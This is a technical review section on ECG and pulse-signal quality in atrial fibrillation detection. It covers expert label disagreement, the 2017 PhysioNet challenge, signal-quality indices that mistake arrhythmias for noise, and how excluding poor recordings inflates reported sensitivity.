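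Experts disagree more on poor recordings. Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, studied an English screening programme in which people aged 65 and over held a small recorder between their thumbs for 30 seconds, four times a day, for up to four weeks. Software and a nurse picked out participants with signs of possible AF. Two very experienced cardiologists then read these participants' ECGs independently, and both gave a diagnosis for 1,843 of them. They could answer "AF", "not AF" or "cannot exclude AF".

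| Quality | ECGs | Agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 1,704 | 88.0% | 0.61 |
| Low | 139 | 63.3% | 0.17 |

The weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between "AF" and "not AF" more than one between either label and "cannot exclude AF". When the weighted kappa is 0.17, one cardiologist's label is a weak standard for scoring a model. But there were few low-quality ECGs, so they produced only about 51 of the 256 disagreements.

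Both figures need careful interpretation. An ECG counted as low quality if the software or either cardiologist labelled it that way, and the cardiologists typically used the label when they could not interpret the rhythm, so some of the disagreement follows from the definition. They also used the label only occasionally, so the adequate group probably included some poor traces. Much of the disagreement was unrelated to noise. One cardiologist diagnosed AF in 72 of the 190 participants and the other in 50, which suggests that they used different thresholds for diagnosing AF.

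More signal seems to help human readers as it helps models. The two cardiologists agreed on 80.0% of participants who had recorded at least 67 adequate ECGs and on 52.6% of the others. Haraldsen, Boskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Interrater agreement in atrial fibrillation diagnosis using one-week single-lead patch ECG monitoring*, used patches that recorded continuously for about a week. Experts reread 200 recordings first classified as AF and 200 first classified as normal rhythm, and confirmed 97% and 99% of them, respectively. All eight changes were between AF and either frequent extra beats from the atria or another fast rhythm, and none came from noise. The experts were not blinded to the first reading, which probably raised the agreement.

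A researcher can test whether disputed labels explain a model's errors on poor recordings by comparing how often the model disagrees with each expert to how often the experts disagree with one another. If the two rates are similar, the labels are not evidence that the model is worse than a human reader. A simultaneous 12-lead ECG provides a better reference because it does not depend on the noisy trace.

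### The PhysioNet challenge of 2017

The best-known example of disputed labels comes from a public competition that PhysioNet ran with Computing in Cardiology, an annual conference. AliveCor donated 12,186 single-lead recordings, each 9 to 61 seconds long, that customers had made with its pocket ECG recorder by holding an electrode in each hand. The organizers gave contestants 8,528 recordings for training and kept 3,658 for a hidden test. The 75 teams that entered had to write programs that labeled each recording as normal rhythm, AF, another rhythm or too noisy to classify.

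The labels went through three versions. AliveCor supplied the first, which an outside company had produced. A second reader had checked only about 10% of those labels. Clifford and colleagues then found that some recordings with a rhythm label were so noisy that identifying the rhythm by eye was virtually impossible. For the second version, they looked through the whole collection and moved some recordings to the noisy class.

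For the third version, the organizers used the contestants' programs to find doubtful labels. They reasoned that if most good programs matched a label, the recording was probably easy and the label right. They ranked the recordings by how much the ten best programs disagreed, and eight experts relabelled the 1,129 most contested test recordings without knowing the earlier labels. At least three experts read each recording, and the average was 5.4.

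Across these versions, the noisy class grew from 21 test recordings (0.6%) to 133 (3.6%) and then to 252 (6.9%), although the signals never changed. If a model's error rates stayed at 40% on unreadable recordings and 3% on the rest, as in the earlier example, the share of its errors that fall in unreadable recordings would rise from 7% under the first version to 50% under the third.

The experts agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.245 over all 1,129 recordings. Two randomly chosen readers of the same recording gave the same label about 49% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. *Machine learning for FDA-approved consumer level point of care diagnostics* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides on the competition, shows the votes on individual recordings. For one recording, three experts voted for normal rhythm, two for AF, one for another rhythm and two for noise,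 so only 5 of the 28 possible pairs of experts agreed.

This kappa is not typical of ECG reading, because the organizers picked contested recordings, the hardest 31% of the test set. If pairs of experts agreed on 95% of the remaining recordings, agreement over the whole test set would be about 81%.

The published votes also show which recordings were contested.

| Label before the experts voted | Test recordings | Of these, contested | Votes for the same label | Votes for "noisy" |
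|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,195 | 386 (18%) | 1,203 of 2,059 (58%) | 367 (18%) |
| AF | 315 | 131 (42%) | 283 of 718 (39%) | 98 (14%) |
| Other rhythm | 1,015 | 525 (52%) | 685 of 2,836 (24%) | 376 (13%) |
| Noisy | 133 | 87 (65%) | 306 of 461 (66%) | 306 (66%) |

Clifford and colleagues do not state whether the four groups reflect the labels before or after the vote, but the totals show that the 87 noisy recordings are those labelled noisy in the second version, before the vote. The final test set had 252 noisy recordings. If only 87 of them had come from the contested group, the other 165 would already have been labelled noisy in the second version, which had only 133 noisy recordings. Provided the organizers changed no other test labels, about 206 of the 1,129 contested recordings ended up in the noisy class.

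For the 87 recordings, experts cast 306 votes for "noisy" and 155 for a rhythm (81 for normal, 51 for another rhythm and 23 for AF). About a third of the votes were for a rhythm, so the experts disagreed about whether the recordings were readable as well as about which rhythm they showed.

Noise made recordings harder for the programs. The ten best programs disagreed on 65% of the noisy recordings and 30% of the others. But noisy recordings made up only 8% of those they disagreed on, while recordings labelled "other rhythm" made up 47%. More than half of the expert votes on those "other rhythm" recordings were for normal rhythm. This suggests that unclear boundaries between rhythms caused more trouble than noise did, although disagreement between programs is only a rough measure of error.

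The final score gave unreadable recordings little weight. It averaged the F1 scores for normal rhythm, AF and other rhythms, and left out the F1 score for the noisy class. Calling a noisy recording normal still counted as a false positive for the normal class, but this lowered the final score only slightly. Suppose a test set has 2,437 normal recordings, and a program labels 2,500 recordings normal, 2,250 of them correctly. Its F1 score for that class is 0.911. If 100 of the wrongly labelled recordings were noisy, labelling them correctly would raise that F1 score to 0.930 and the final score by only 0.006.

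Four teams tied for first place with a score of 0.83. A weighted vote of 45 programs scored 0.858, and adding measures of signal quality to the vote raised this to 0.868. In *Abductive reasoning as the basis to reproduce expert criteria*, one of the winning teams describes relabelling part of the training set by hand to make it more consistent, which may also have helped. The team scored 0.83 in the official stage and 0.85 in a follow-up stage with a much simpler model, but these scores do not show how much the relabelling contributed.

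In *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*, De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues (2025) estimated how many apparent errors were really faults in the labels. They ran a commercial network, trained on other data, on the 8,528 training recordings, and cardiologists reviewed the cases in which the network and the label disagreed about AF. After the review, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.4%, and the share of AF alarms that were right rose from 75.2% to 78.0%. The review removed roughly 25 of about 330 errors, so label faults explain less than a tenth of the network's errors on this set. The review could only raise the network's measured accuracy, because nobody looked for cases in which the network and the label were both wrong.

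### Forced answers

A network whose classes are all rhythms has to label an unreadable recording as one of them, so some of its errors occur because it has no class for unreadable recordings. Running the same network on the same recordings with and without an option to decline shows how many errors the option removes and how many correct answers are lost.

Some networks have a class for unreadable signal from the start. The beat classifier in *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) recognized 97.2% of the beats that belonged to its class for noise and unspecified beats. In its rare mistakes, it typically confused two kinds of extra beat with each other or noisy signal with that class, but no count shows which mistake was more common.

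*Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) gives full counts for a network tested on 1,039 three-lead recordings from a Finnish hospital, each 24 to 48 hours long. This appears to be the network that Rantula and colleagues tested on the chest strap, since both were trained on 15,816 recordings. Reviewers called a segment unreadable if noise in all three leads hid the QRS complexes.

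| Network's label | AF or flutter | Other rhythm | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF or flutter | 2,918.2 h | 1.0 h | 0.1 h |
| Other rhythm | 109.1 h | 21,925.0 h | 1.5 h |
| Unreadable | 1.5 h | 24.3 h | 91.3 h |

The network recognized 91.3 of the 92.9 unreadable hours and gave a rhythm to the other 1.6. Those 1.6 hours made up about 1% of its total error time, counting both wrong rhythms and rhythms given to unreadable signals. On the chest strap, that share was about a fifth. The strap supplied only one lead, and the physician there used a broader definition of unreadable. With the extra class for unreadable signals, the network discarded only 25.8 readable hours, typically ones in which two leads had large artifacts and only the third showed the beats.

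If the network had been forced to label the unreadable hours and had got them all wrong, those 92.9 hours would still have been fewer than the 109.1 hours of AF or flutter that it labelled as another rhythm. The nine recordings with the lowest sensitivity all showed flutter, mostly the form in which every second atrial wave reaches the ventricles and some of the waves are hidden in the QRS complexes. On the chest strap, too, disease caused more errors than noise. The network also raised a false AF alarm in 11 of the 897 recordings without AF or flutter. Nine of those 11 showed frequent early beats, sudden changes of rhythm or slowed conduction, and only two were noisy.

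This result is partly due to how little of the signal was unreadable. Only 92.9 hours, or 0.4% of the total, were unreadable, and 58.6 of those hours came from six recordings with failed leads or poor skin contact. The study shows that a network can learn to recognize unreadable signal, but it provides little evidence about devices that produce a much larger share of it.

### Gaps in the training data

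Developers often remove poor recordings before they train or test a model. *Digital biomarkers and artificial intelligence for mass diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* (2020) discarded stretches of signal in which two programs detected different heartbeats, and excluded any recording that lost more than 75% of its stretches. This makes sense for a study of rhythm, but a network that has never seen an unreadable trace may respond to one unpredictably. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, networks trained only on filtered recordings responded unpredictably to drift.

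Adding unreadable recordings to the training set has a predictable effect, which depends on how the developers label them. Suppose a second recorder supplies the true rhythm, and a fraction qₖ of the unreadable recordings has rhythm k. If the traces really hold no information, the network gives all of them the same probabilities pₖ, and its average penalty is

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

This is smallest when pₖ = qₖ, so the network learns to output how common each rhythm is among such recordings. If it has to choose one rhythm, it still makes as many errors as the floor requires, but its probabilities show the uncertainty. If the developers label the recordings "unreadable" instead, the network learns to output that label rather than a rhythm.

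To separate errors caused by a gap in the training data from those caused by lost information, a researcher can train two copies of a network, one with unreadable recordings and one without. The researcher then compares them on new unreadable recordings whose rhythm is known from a second device. If the copy trained with unreadable recordings makes fewer errors, the difference measures the effect of the gap. Errors that remain when the error rate can fall no further come from lost information. The network's probabilities also help separate the two causes. If 8% of unreadable recordings show AF and a network gives most of them a 95% probability of AF, lost information can't explain those predictions, because the best estimate from an empty trace is 8%.

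A model may not learn to recognize unreadable recordings from a handful of examples. In the first version of the 2017 challenge's labels, only 46 of the 8,528 training recordings were labeled noisy, compared with 284 in the second. Teams that trained on the first version therefore had very few examples of unreadable recordings, and other recordings that were just as bad had rhythm labels.

### Illness and signal quality

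Sicker patients may produce worse recordings. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) expected tremor, seizures, confusion and agitation to affect the signals of patients in intensive care. If sicker patients do produce worse recordings, disease is more common among unreadable recordings than readable ones, and a model that falls back on the most common findings will be wrong more often when it can't read the signal.

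Suppose 500 of 10,000 people have AF, and the recording fails for 20% of them and 5% of the others. The unreadable group then has 100 people with AF and 475 without, so 17% of it has AF, compared with 4% of the readable group. A model trained on the readable recordings would underestimate the risk in the unreadable group by a factor of four. A study that leaves out the unreadable recordings would also measure the model's sensitivity on only 400 of the 500 people with AF.

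Age is linked to both AF and unreadable recordings. In *The feasibility of population screening for paroxysmal atrial fibrillation*, which comes from the same English screening programme as Hibbitt and colleagues' data, 98.0% of those who took part for three weeks supplied at least 56 interpretable ECGs, compared with 91.1% of those aged 85 or over. Screening found AF in 2.6% of all participants and in 9.2% of the oldest group. A model's errors on poor recordings could therefore rise partly because the people recorded are older and more often have AF. The figures do not show that AF itself makes a recording worse.

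Evidence linking illness to poor signal quality is weaker for the optical pulse signal. *Quality Assessment and Morphological Analysis of Photoplethysmography in Daily Life* describes recordings of about a day from 19 healthy people and 12 cancer patients. Dias, Toledo and colleagues (2023) cite the result in *Quality Assessment of Photoplethysmography Signals for Cardiovascular Biomarkers Monitoring Using Wearable Devices* as 44% good-quality beats in the healthy group and 13% in the patients. But the patients were 20 years older on average, and 10 of the 12 were women, compared with 6 of the 19 healthy people, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of cancer from the effects of age and sex. Movement had a far larger effect, with 94% good beats at rest and 9% during activity.

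A much larger study, *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025), analysed signals from 1,142 people, 110 of whom reported diabetes. It found no significant association between diabetes and any of three signal quality scores, though the data are still consistent with a modest effect, such as a drop of 3 or 4 dB in signal-to-noise ratio. Posture made a larger difference, with a median ratio of 18.6 dB lying down, 13.7 dB sitting with the hand in the lap and 9.0 dB standing with the arm hanging.

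Two of the three scores rose with age, the opposite of what the screening programme would suggest. Charlton and colleagues think the pulse becomes more regular and simpler in shape with age, which raises these scores without improving the measurement. All their volunteers were resting in a laboratory, so the study did not include the frail or restless patients whose illness would be most likely to spoil a signal.

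A better test would follow the same people through healthy and sick periods, with the same device and activity, and have experts rate the signals. A second recorder that keeps working when the first fails would show directly whether disease is more common during the unreadable stretches.

### False alarms on good signals

Bedside monitors in intensive care provide a large set of errors sorted by signal quality. Drew and colleagues stored all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. Four nurses with research training judged 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm problems, such as a stopped heart or a run of fast ventricular beats. They could use seven ECG leads, and often blood pressure and oxygen signals as well. Pairs of nurses agreed on 95% of 300 alarms that both had judged (kappa 0.86). The nurses found 11,251 of the 12,671 alarms (88.8%)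 to be false.

The nurses also rated the ECG at the time of each alarm. Three quarters of the ECGs were good, with all waves clearly visible in every lead. The nurses rated the signal poor, meaning unanalysable, for 9.3% of the false alarms (about 1,050) and 0.9% of the true ones (about 13). About 99% of the alarms on poor signals were therefore false, compared with 88% on better signals. Even so, over 90% of the false alarms occurred on readable signals.

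One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms because a left bundle branch block had made the QRS complexes too small in the limb leads for the monitor to detect. The chest lead showed them clearly. Even without this patient, at most 19% of the false alarms would have occurred during poor signals.

Most of the other errors also had little to do with noise. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart and 94% of those for a pause, at least one of the seven leads showed a QRS complex that the monitor had missed. Wide QRS complexes from a conduction block or a pacemaker often set off false alarms for ventricular rhythms. The monitors followed fixed criteria, such as six ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or faster, so a trained network's errors could follow a different pattern. But a network that reads only one or two leads would encounter the same small or wide complexes.

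The monitors could also abstain when artifact persisted, by turning off detection of dangerous rhythms and sounding a technical alarm instead. The worst stretches could therefore produce few false rhythm alarms, which lowers the share of errors on poor signals. The nurses judged only alarms that had occurred, so their counts leave out any real arrhythmias the monitors missed while detection was off.

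## Signal-quality checks and the illness they mistake for noise

Many systems check the quality of each recording before passing it to the diagnostic model. A good check would prevent most errors caused by unreadable recordings, with few drawbacks. But many checks measure how closely a recording resembles a normal heartbeat, so a clean recording of an abnormal heartbeat can also fail.

### How a check works

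Software usually cuts the signal into strips of about ten seconds. For each strip it computes one or more signal-quality indices, numbers that estimate whether the strip is good enough to analyse. Strips that meet a threshold go to the diagnostic model. The device may discard the others, ask for a new recording or, as some smartwatches do, report an inconclusive result.

Developers set the thresholds using strips that experts have labelled usable or unusable. According to *Assessing ECG signal quality indices to discriminate ECGs with artefacts* (Daluwatte, Johannesen and colleagues, 2016), "usable" often means only that an expert could work out a reliable heart rate, and the collections of strips often lack abnormal rhythms. Thresholds set on such collections separate noise from normal heartbeats, so they may class an abnormal heartbeat as either usable or noise.

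### Five kinds of index

*SQI Quality Evaluation Mechanism of Single-Lead ECG Signal* (Zhao and Zhang, 2018) combines four typical indices: agreement between beat detectors, the share of power in the QRS band, kurtosis, and the power of baseline drift. Other common indices compare each beat with a template or one lead with another.

Two programs with different methods each locate the QRS complexes, and the index measures how well they agree. If they find n₁ and n₂ beats and m of these coincide, one form of the index is m / (n₁ + n₂ − m). Noise triggers the two programs at different moments, so the index falls. An irregular rhythm has little effect by itself, because both programs can find a normal-shaped beat whenever it occurs. An unusual beat shape can have a larger effect. If a strip has ten beats with tall T waves, and one program counts each T wave as a beat, then n₁ = 10, n₂ = 20 and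 m = 10, so the index is 50% even though the trace has no noise.

Template matching averages the QRS complexes in a strip and measures how well each one correlates with that average, where 1 means an identical shape and 0 an unrelated one. The index is the mean of these correlations. One odd beat among ten hardly matters, since even a beat with an unrelated shape leaves the index at about 0.91. But in a pattern called bigeminy, every second beat is an extra one, often from the ventricles. Suppose the two kinds of beat are equally large and their shapes have correlation ρ. Each then has the same correlation with the average shape:

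r = (1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

Unrelated shapes (ρ = 0) give 0.71, and partly opposite ones (ρ = −0.5) give 0.50.

Farrokhi, Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity*, require at least 0.70. They also require that the gaps between beats vary by no more than 10% and that no more than 15% of successive gaps change abruptly. They describe abrupt changes as non-physiological. In bigeminy with gaps of 500 and 1,100 milliseconds, the variation is 38% and every change is abrupt. With ρ = −0.5, a clean strip of this rhythm fails three of their four rules. That is acceptable in their study, which measures small variations in normal rhythm, but the same rules would discard the evidence in a search for arrhythmias.

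Band-power indices depend on most of the QRS complex's energy being around 10 Hz. One index divides the power between 5 and 14 Hz by the power between 5 and 50 Hz, so muscle noise lowers it. A wide QRS complex also lowers it, because much of its power is below 5 Hz, outside both bands. If a normal beat contributes 9 units between 5 and 14 Hz and faint noise contributes 1 unit between 14 and 50 Hz, the index is 0.90. If a wide beat contributes only 2 units between 5 and 14 Hz, the same noise lowers the index to 0.67.

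Kurtosis measures how far a signal consists of rare, extreme values. For voltages x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3, and a normal ECG scores much higher because it is nearly flat between tall spikes. As a crude model, treat the trace as flat except for QRS complexes of constant height that fill a fraction p of the time. The kurtosis is then

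K = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

At 60 beats a minute with QRS complexes of 100 milliseconds, the complexes take up a fraction p = 0.10 of the recording, and the kurtosis K is 8.1. A fast rhythm of 180 beats a minute with narrow complexes of 80 milliseconds has a K of 2.5, and ventricular tachycardia at the same rate with complexes of 160 milliseconds has a K of 1.0. In this model, both fast rhythms score worse than Gaussian noise, which has a K of 3.

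Some checks compare leads because a heartbeat reaches every lead at nearly the same moment, whereas a loose electrode disturbs only the leads that depend on it. *False Alarm Reduction in BSN-Based Cardiac Monitoring* describes a set of rules that looks for empty leads, spikes and points where the traces of different leads cross, and tests how robustly software can detect the QRS complexes. The rules were right for 92.5% of the recordings in a public collection. Disease can also make the leads differ, as in the San Francisco patient whose bundle branch block shrank the QRS complexes in the limb leads but left them clear in the chest lead.

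### Testing the indices on real arrhythmias

Daluwatte and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration measured how well 18 published indices separate arrhythmia from artifact. They used ten-second strips from bedside monitors that had just sounded an alarm. The arrhythmia group had 330 good-quality strips from true alarms, and the artifact group had 133 poor-quality strips from false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for six of the indices.

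| Index | All three rhythms | Stopped heart | Very slow | Very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template correlation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Noise left after subtracting the median beat | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Baseline drift | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Kurtosis | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Mean heart rate | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Band-power ratio | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

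Every index in the table except template correlation worked well for some rhythms and poorly for others. The drift index, for example, worked well for slow hearts but was nearly useless for stopped ones, perhaps because a long pause changes the low-frequency content of the trace. The figures for very fast rhythms are uncertain because only seven artifact strips were available for comparison.

Template correlation looks safe here partly because of the rhythms the team tested. In a slow or fast rhythm, the beats usually still resemble one another. Daluwatte and colleagues left out ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation, doubting that the indices would apply to such distorted waveforms. The kurtosis calculation predicts the worst result for these rhythms. The reviewers also called a strip poor when artifacts had misled the beat detector, which favours any index that depends on detected beats.

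Some checks reject strips based on heart rate. One published check rejects strips below 40 or above 180 beats a minute, but four of the true tachycardias in this test were faster than 180. Daluwatte and colleagues recommend setting the upper limit above the fastest rate a heart can plausibly reach, arguably 200 to 300.

Rahman, Karmakar and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices*, tested five statistical indices, including kurtosis and QRS power, and found that their performance varied considerably with strip length and dataset. On PTB-XL, Yanık's composite index separated recordings with annotated artifacts from the others barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.516.

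### An index that requires a regular rhythm

The cepstral quality index shows the conflict between regularity and disease most directly. Castiglioni, Parati and Faini (2022) describe it in *Cepstral Analysis for Scoring the Quality of Electrocardiograms for Heart Rate Variability*. A signal that repeats once a second has a spectrum with evenly spaced peaks at 1 Hz, 2 Hz, 3 Hz and so on. The program takes the logarithm of this spectrum and computes a second spectrum from it, called the cepstrum. Because the original peaks are evenly spaced, they produce one main peak in the cepstrum, at the interval between heartbeats. The index is the share of the cepstrum's power in that peak and its first multiple.

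Two clean strips of normal rhythm scored 91.1% and 67.2% on the signal-quality index, and a noisy strip scored 29.3%. A clean strip of atrial fibrillation scored 22.1%, lower than the noisy one, because its beats come at uneven intervals and its spectrum has no regularly spaced peaks. In simulated ECGs, a single premature beat in ten seconds lowered the index substantially. Smooth changes in heart rate lowered it less than random ones did.

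The team then applied the index to 6,072 recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, of which 5,050 showed normal rhythm, 738 showed AF and 284 were noisy. A cut-off of 47% accepted 85.2% of the normal recordings and rejected 79.0% of the AF and noisy recordings combined, or about 807. At most 284 of those were noisy, so the cut-off rejected at least 523 of the 738 AF recordings (71%).

Castiglioni and colleagues designed the index to select recordings for studies of heart-rate variability, which require normal rhythm, and they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish noise from arrhythmia. It becomes dangerous if a developer reuses it as a general measure of signal quality in a device that looks for atrial fibrillation.

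In *Normal ranges for fetal electrocardiogram values for the healthy fetus*, Verdurmen, Lempersz and colleagues (2016) also expect their software to misclassify some fetal arrhythmias as poor signal quality, because an arrhythmia, like noise, weakens the correlation between successive beats. They accept these errors because their study concerns healthy fetuses.

### Checks learned from examples

Instead of choosing indices by hand, developers can train a network on strips labelled clean or noisy. The network then uses whatever separates the two groups. If every clean example comes from a heart in normal rhythm, "no noise" and "normal rhythm" fit the labels equally well, and training does not favor the first. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework* warns that the available signal-quality datasets contain few ECGs from sick patients, so algorithms may filter out clean signals recorded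 during illness.

*Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of this effect. The team did the work as a bachelor project at the Technical University of Denmark in the summer of 2022 and posted it in September 2026. They converted ten-second strips into images that show how the signal's power at each frequency changes over time, and trained the last layers of an existing image network to sort them into clean and noisy. The 40,000 training strips came from wearable recordings of 24 people, 21 of whom had AF. The labels came from decision rules combined with template matching, which the team had adjusted to work better on AF, and not from experts.

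Two cardiologists had labelled 1,602 other strips from the same collection. The network flagged 215 of the 221 noisy strips and passed 1,253 of the 1,381 clean ones. The team then applied the network to other public collections.

| Type of recording | Collection | Amount | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test | 1.5 hours | 2.2% |
| Normal rhythm | Chapman-Shaoxing | 1,826 ECGs | 91.0% |
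| AF | Chapman-Shaoxing | 1,780 ECGs | 65.8% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the ventricles) | Chapman-Shaoxing | 587 ECGs | 58.8% |
| Normal rhythm | Ningbo | 6,058 ECGs | 90.6% |
| Paced beats | Ningbo | 265 ECGs | 57.7% |
| The 59 rarest abnormal findings | Ningbo | 1,445 ECGs | 51.2% |

The network recognised noise almost perfectly, but it also rejected nearly half of the ECGs showing the rarest diseases. Across the Ningbo collection, it rejected 9.4% of the ECGs labelled as a slow, fast or ordinary rhythm from the heart's normal pacemaker, and 33.7% of the rest.

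AF was the main disease in the training data, so a lack of examples does not explain the result for AF. The network rejected 128 clean strips in the cardiologists' test set. Even if all of them showed AF, it passed at least 83% of the 747 AF strips. On the Chapman-Shaoxing ECGs, it passed 65.8% of the AF recordings. Those ECGs were recorded in a hospital and used a different electrode position, so they were probably unlike the data used to train the check.

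Some of the rejected ECGs may really have been noisy. Mao and colleagues treat the Chapman-Shaoxing collection as clean without having had each recording graded. Sicker patients may also produce worse signals. In *Automated Signal Quality Assessment of Single-Lead ECG Recordings* (Lueken, Gramlich and colleagues, 2023), experts rated one-minute ECGs from 7,031 older people screened in German pharmacies. They rated 158 of the 374 AF recordings poor (42%), compared with 1,185 of the 6,580 normal ones (18%).

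The gap has at least two possible explanations. People with AF may have held the device less steadily, or the experts may have given AF recordings lower marks because they graded quality by how easily they could identify the rhythm. AF has no P wave to help with that, and this device's input filter weakens P waves anyway. Whatever the cause, a network that copied these experts perfectly and rejected every "poor" recording would discard AF recordings more than twice as often as recordings of normal rhythm.

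### How rejected patients vanish from the score

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have AF and the rest have normal rhythm. A quality check passes 65.8% of the AF recordings and 91.0% of the normal ones, as Mao and colleagues' network did on Chapman-Shaoxing. A classifier with 95% sensitivity then reads the recordings that pass.

| | AF | Normal rhythm | Share with AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
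| Accepted | 658 | 8,190 | 7% |
| Rejected | 342 | 810 | 30% |

The classifier finds 625 of the 658 accepted cases, so its developers can correctly report a sensitivity of 95% on accepted recordings. The complete system finds 625 of all 1,000 cases, or about 63%. The check rejected 342 of the 375 missed cases and the classifier missed the other 33, so improving the classifier would barely help. In this example, a rejected recording is four times as likely as an accepted one to come from someone with AF.

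A new recording helps only if the cause of the rejection is temporary. If each attempt had an independent 34.2% chance of rejection, 96% of people with AF would pass within three attempts. But if the check is rejecting the rhythm itself, the second and third recordings will fail for the same reason as the first.

Published accuracy figures often cover only the signals that passed a quality check. *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reviews 57 studies, published between July 2019 and December 2022, that detect atrial fibrillation from the optical pulse signal. In 54% of them, the researchers took steps to exclude poor signals. One team kept only 314 of 2,728 strips, or 11.5%. Ding and colleagues warn that exclusion delays detection and may inflate reported performance, because nobody counts the errors a detector would have made on the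 discarded signals.

One detector in their review shows how excluding poor recordings can raise a device's reported sensitivity while reducing the number of AF strips it finds. The detector's sensitivity was 97.2% on good signals and 72% on poor ones, while its specificity was nearly the same on both (99.6% and 99.7%). If 30% of the AF strips were poor, a device that analysed everything would find 89.6% of all AF strips. A device that discarded the poor strips would report a sensitivity of 97.2% but find only 68.0% of all AF strips, and it would avoid hardly any false alarms.

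Excluding noisy signal does the most harm when the disease comes and goes. *Signal Quality Assessment of a Novel ECG Electrode for Motion Artifact Reduction* notes that so much of a noisy recording from daily life can be excluded that intermittent arrhythmias go undetected. If a person's AF lasts two minutes a week, those minutes may be the only chance to record it.

### Checks fitted to the rhythm

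One remedy is to judge each strip by standards suited to the rhythm it may contain. *ECG signal quality during arrhythmia and its application to false alarm reduction* (2013) supports this with evidence from more than 33,000 hand-graded strips and another 12,000 that were artificially corrupted. Its classifier combined several signal-quality indices and was up to 99% accurate in normal rhythm and up to 95% in arrhythmias, but accuracy varied greatly between rhythms. The study recommends separate training for each rhythm, which would require far more labelled data. Halvaei and colleagues add that the evaluation left out strips with brief noise, on which the annotators would probably have disagreed, so accuracy on everyday recordings may be lower.

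Rhythm-specific checks require knowing the rhythm, which is what the diagnostic model is supposed to determine. Bedside monitors partly avoid this problem because each alarm is for a specific suspected rhythm. When the alarm is for a stopped heart, the software only has to decide whether the strip looks more like a stopped heart or an artifact. A screening device starts without a suspected rhythm. It could run one check per rhythm and accept a strip that passes any of them, but every added check gives noise another chance to be accepted. Five checks that each accepted 2% of noise could together accept up to 10%.

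### Training on quality and disease together

A second remedy is to include sick patients among the clean examples. In *Assessing the impact of signal quality on heart rate detection*, Zhao, Lahdenoja and colleagues (2026) recorded the wrist pulse of 49 hospital patients for up to a day, 35 in normal rhythm and 14 in AF. They labelled the quality of every stretch and trained their check on both rhythms. The AUROC was 0.961 on other patients from the same hospital and 0.906 on recordings from an American hospital. When they measured heart rate from signals selected by the check instead of by hand labels, the average error differed by 0.25 beats a minute in normal rhythm and 0.62 in AF. The check was therefore still useful in AF, though somewhat less reliable. However, only six patients in the test set had AF.

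A single network can also learn both tasks, with "unreadable" as one of its outputs alongside the rhythms. The Finnish network that Sedha and colleagues tested on three-lead recordings works this way. It labelled 0.05% of the time in AF or flutter as unreadable, compared with 0.11% in other rhythms, so it did not discard AF or flutter more often than other rhythms. This is the best evidence for joint training, although the recordings were unusually clean.

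The multi-task framework whose paper warned about missing disease trains one network to grade signal quality and to locate and remove noise within the strip. Its clean examples come from PTB-XL and a smaller collection of patients' ECGs, to which the team added noise. A separate program selected these examples using kurtosis, power in certain frequency bands and the variation in beat intervals, so it may have removed unusual ECGs before the network trained on them. The network's accuracy on the Brno quality database was 95.7%, but the results are not split by rhythm, so they do not show whether it passes more diseased ECGs.

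Joint training needs recordings labeled for both signal quality and rhythm. The *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database*, which covers patients during surgery, provides them. Its annotators could mark a stretch as poor quality and still label its rhythm, and they used the label "noise" only where they could not detect the QRS complexes.

### Weighting the signal instead of excluding it

A check that accepts or rejects whole strips discards any readable beats in the strips it rejects. Halvaei and colleagues' network instead discards individual false beats, which removed many false alarms in AF screening without losing sensitivity in their main test. Ding and colleagues suggest scoring quality on a continuous scale and using the score either to remove only signals with no useful information or as an extra input to the diagnostic model.

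*SQUWA*, by an overlapping team, puts the second idea into practice. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *SQUWA*, trained one network to grade the pulse signal, using 18,055 strips from 13 stroke patients in which annotators had marked the bad stretches. It gives each moment t of a 30-second strip a quality score qₜ. A second network looks for AF and gives each moment a weight

wₜ = exp(a qₜ) / Σⱼ exp(a qⱼ)

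where a is a number that the network computes from the signal. If a = 3, a moment with a quality of 1 counts about 20 times as much as a moment with a quality of 0. The network sums the information from all moments with these weights and then computes the probability of AF.

The team trained the second network on 5.8 million strips from 13,432 hospital patients. The labels came from bedside monitor alarms, and the team estimates that about a quarter of them were wrong. It then tested *SQUWA* and a similar network that does not use quality scores on three datasets from other sources.

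| Test collection | AUROC without quality scores | AUROC of *SQUWA* |
|---|---|---|
| Public wrist recordings, 163 patients | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Wrist recordings from a second hospital, 98 patients | 0.82 | 0.90 |
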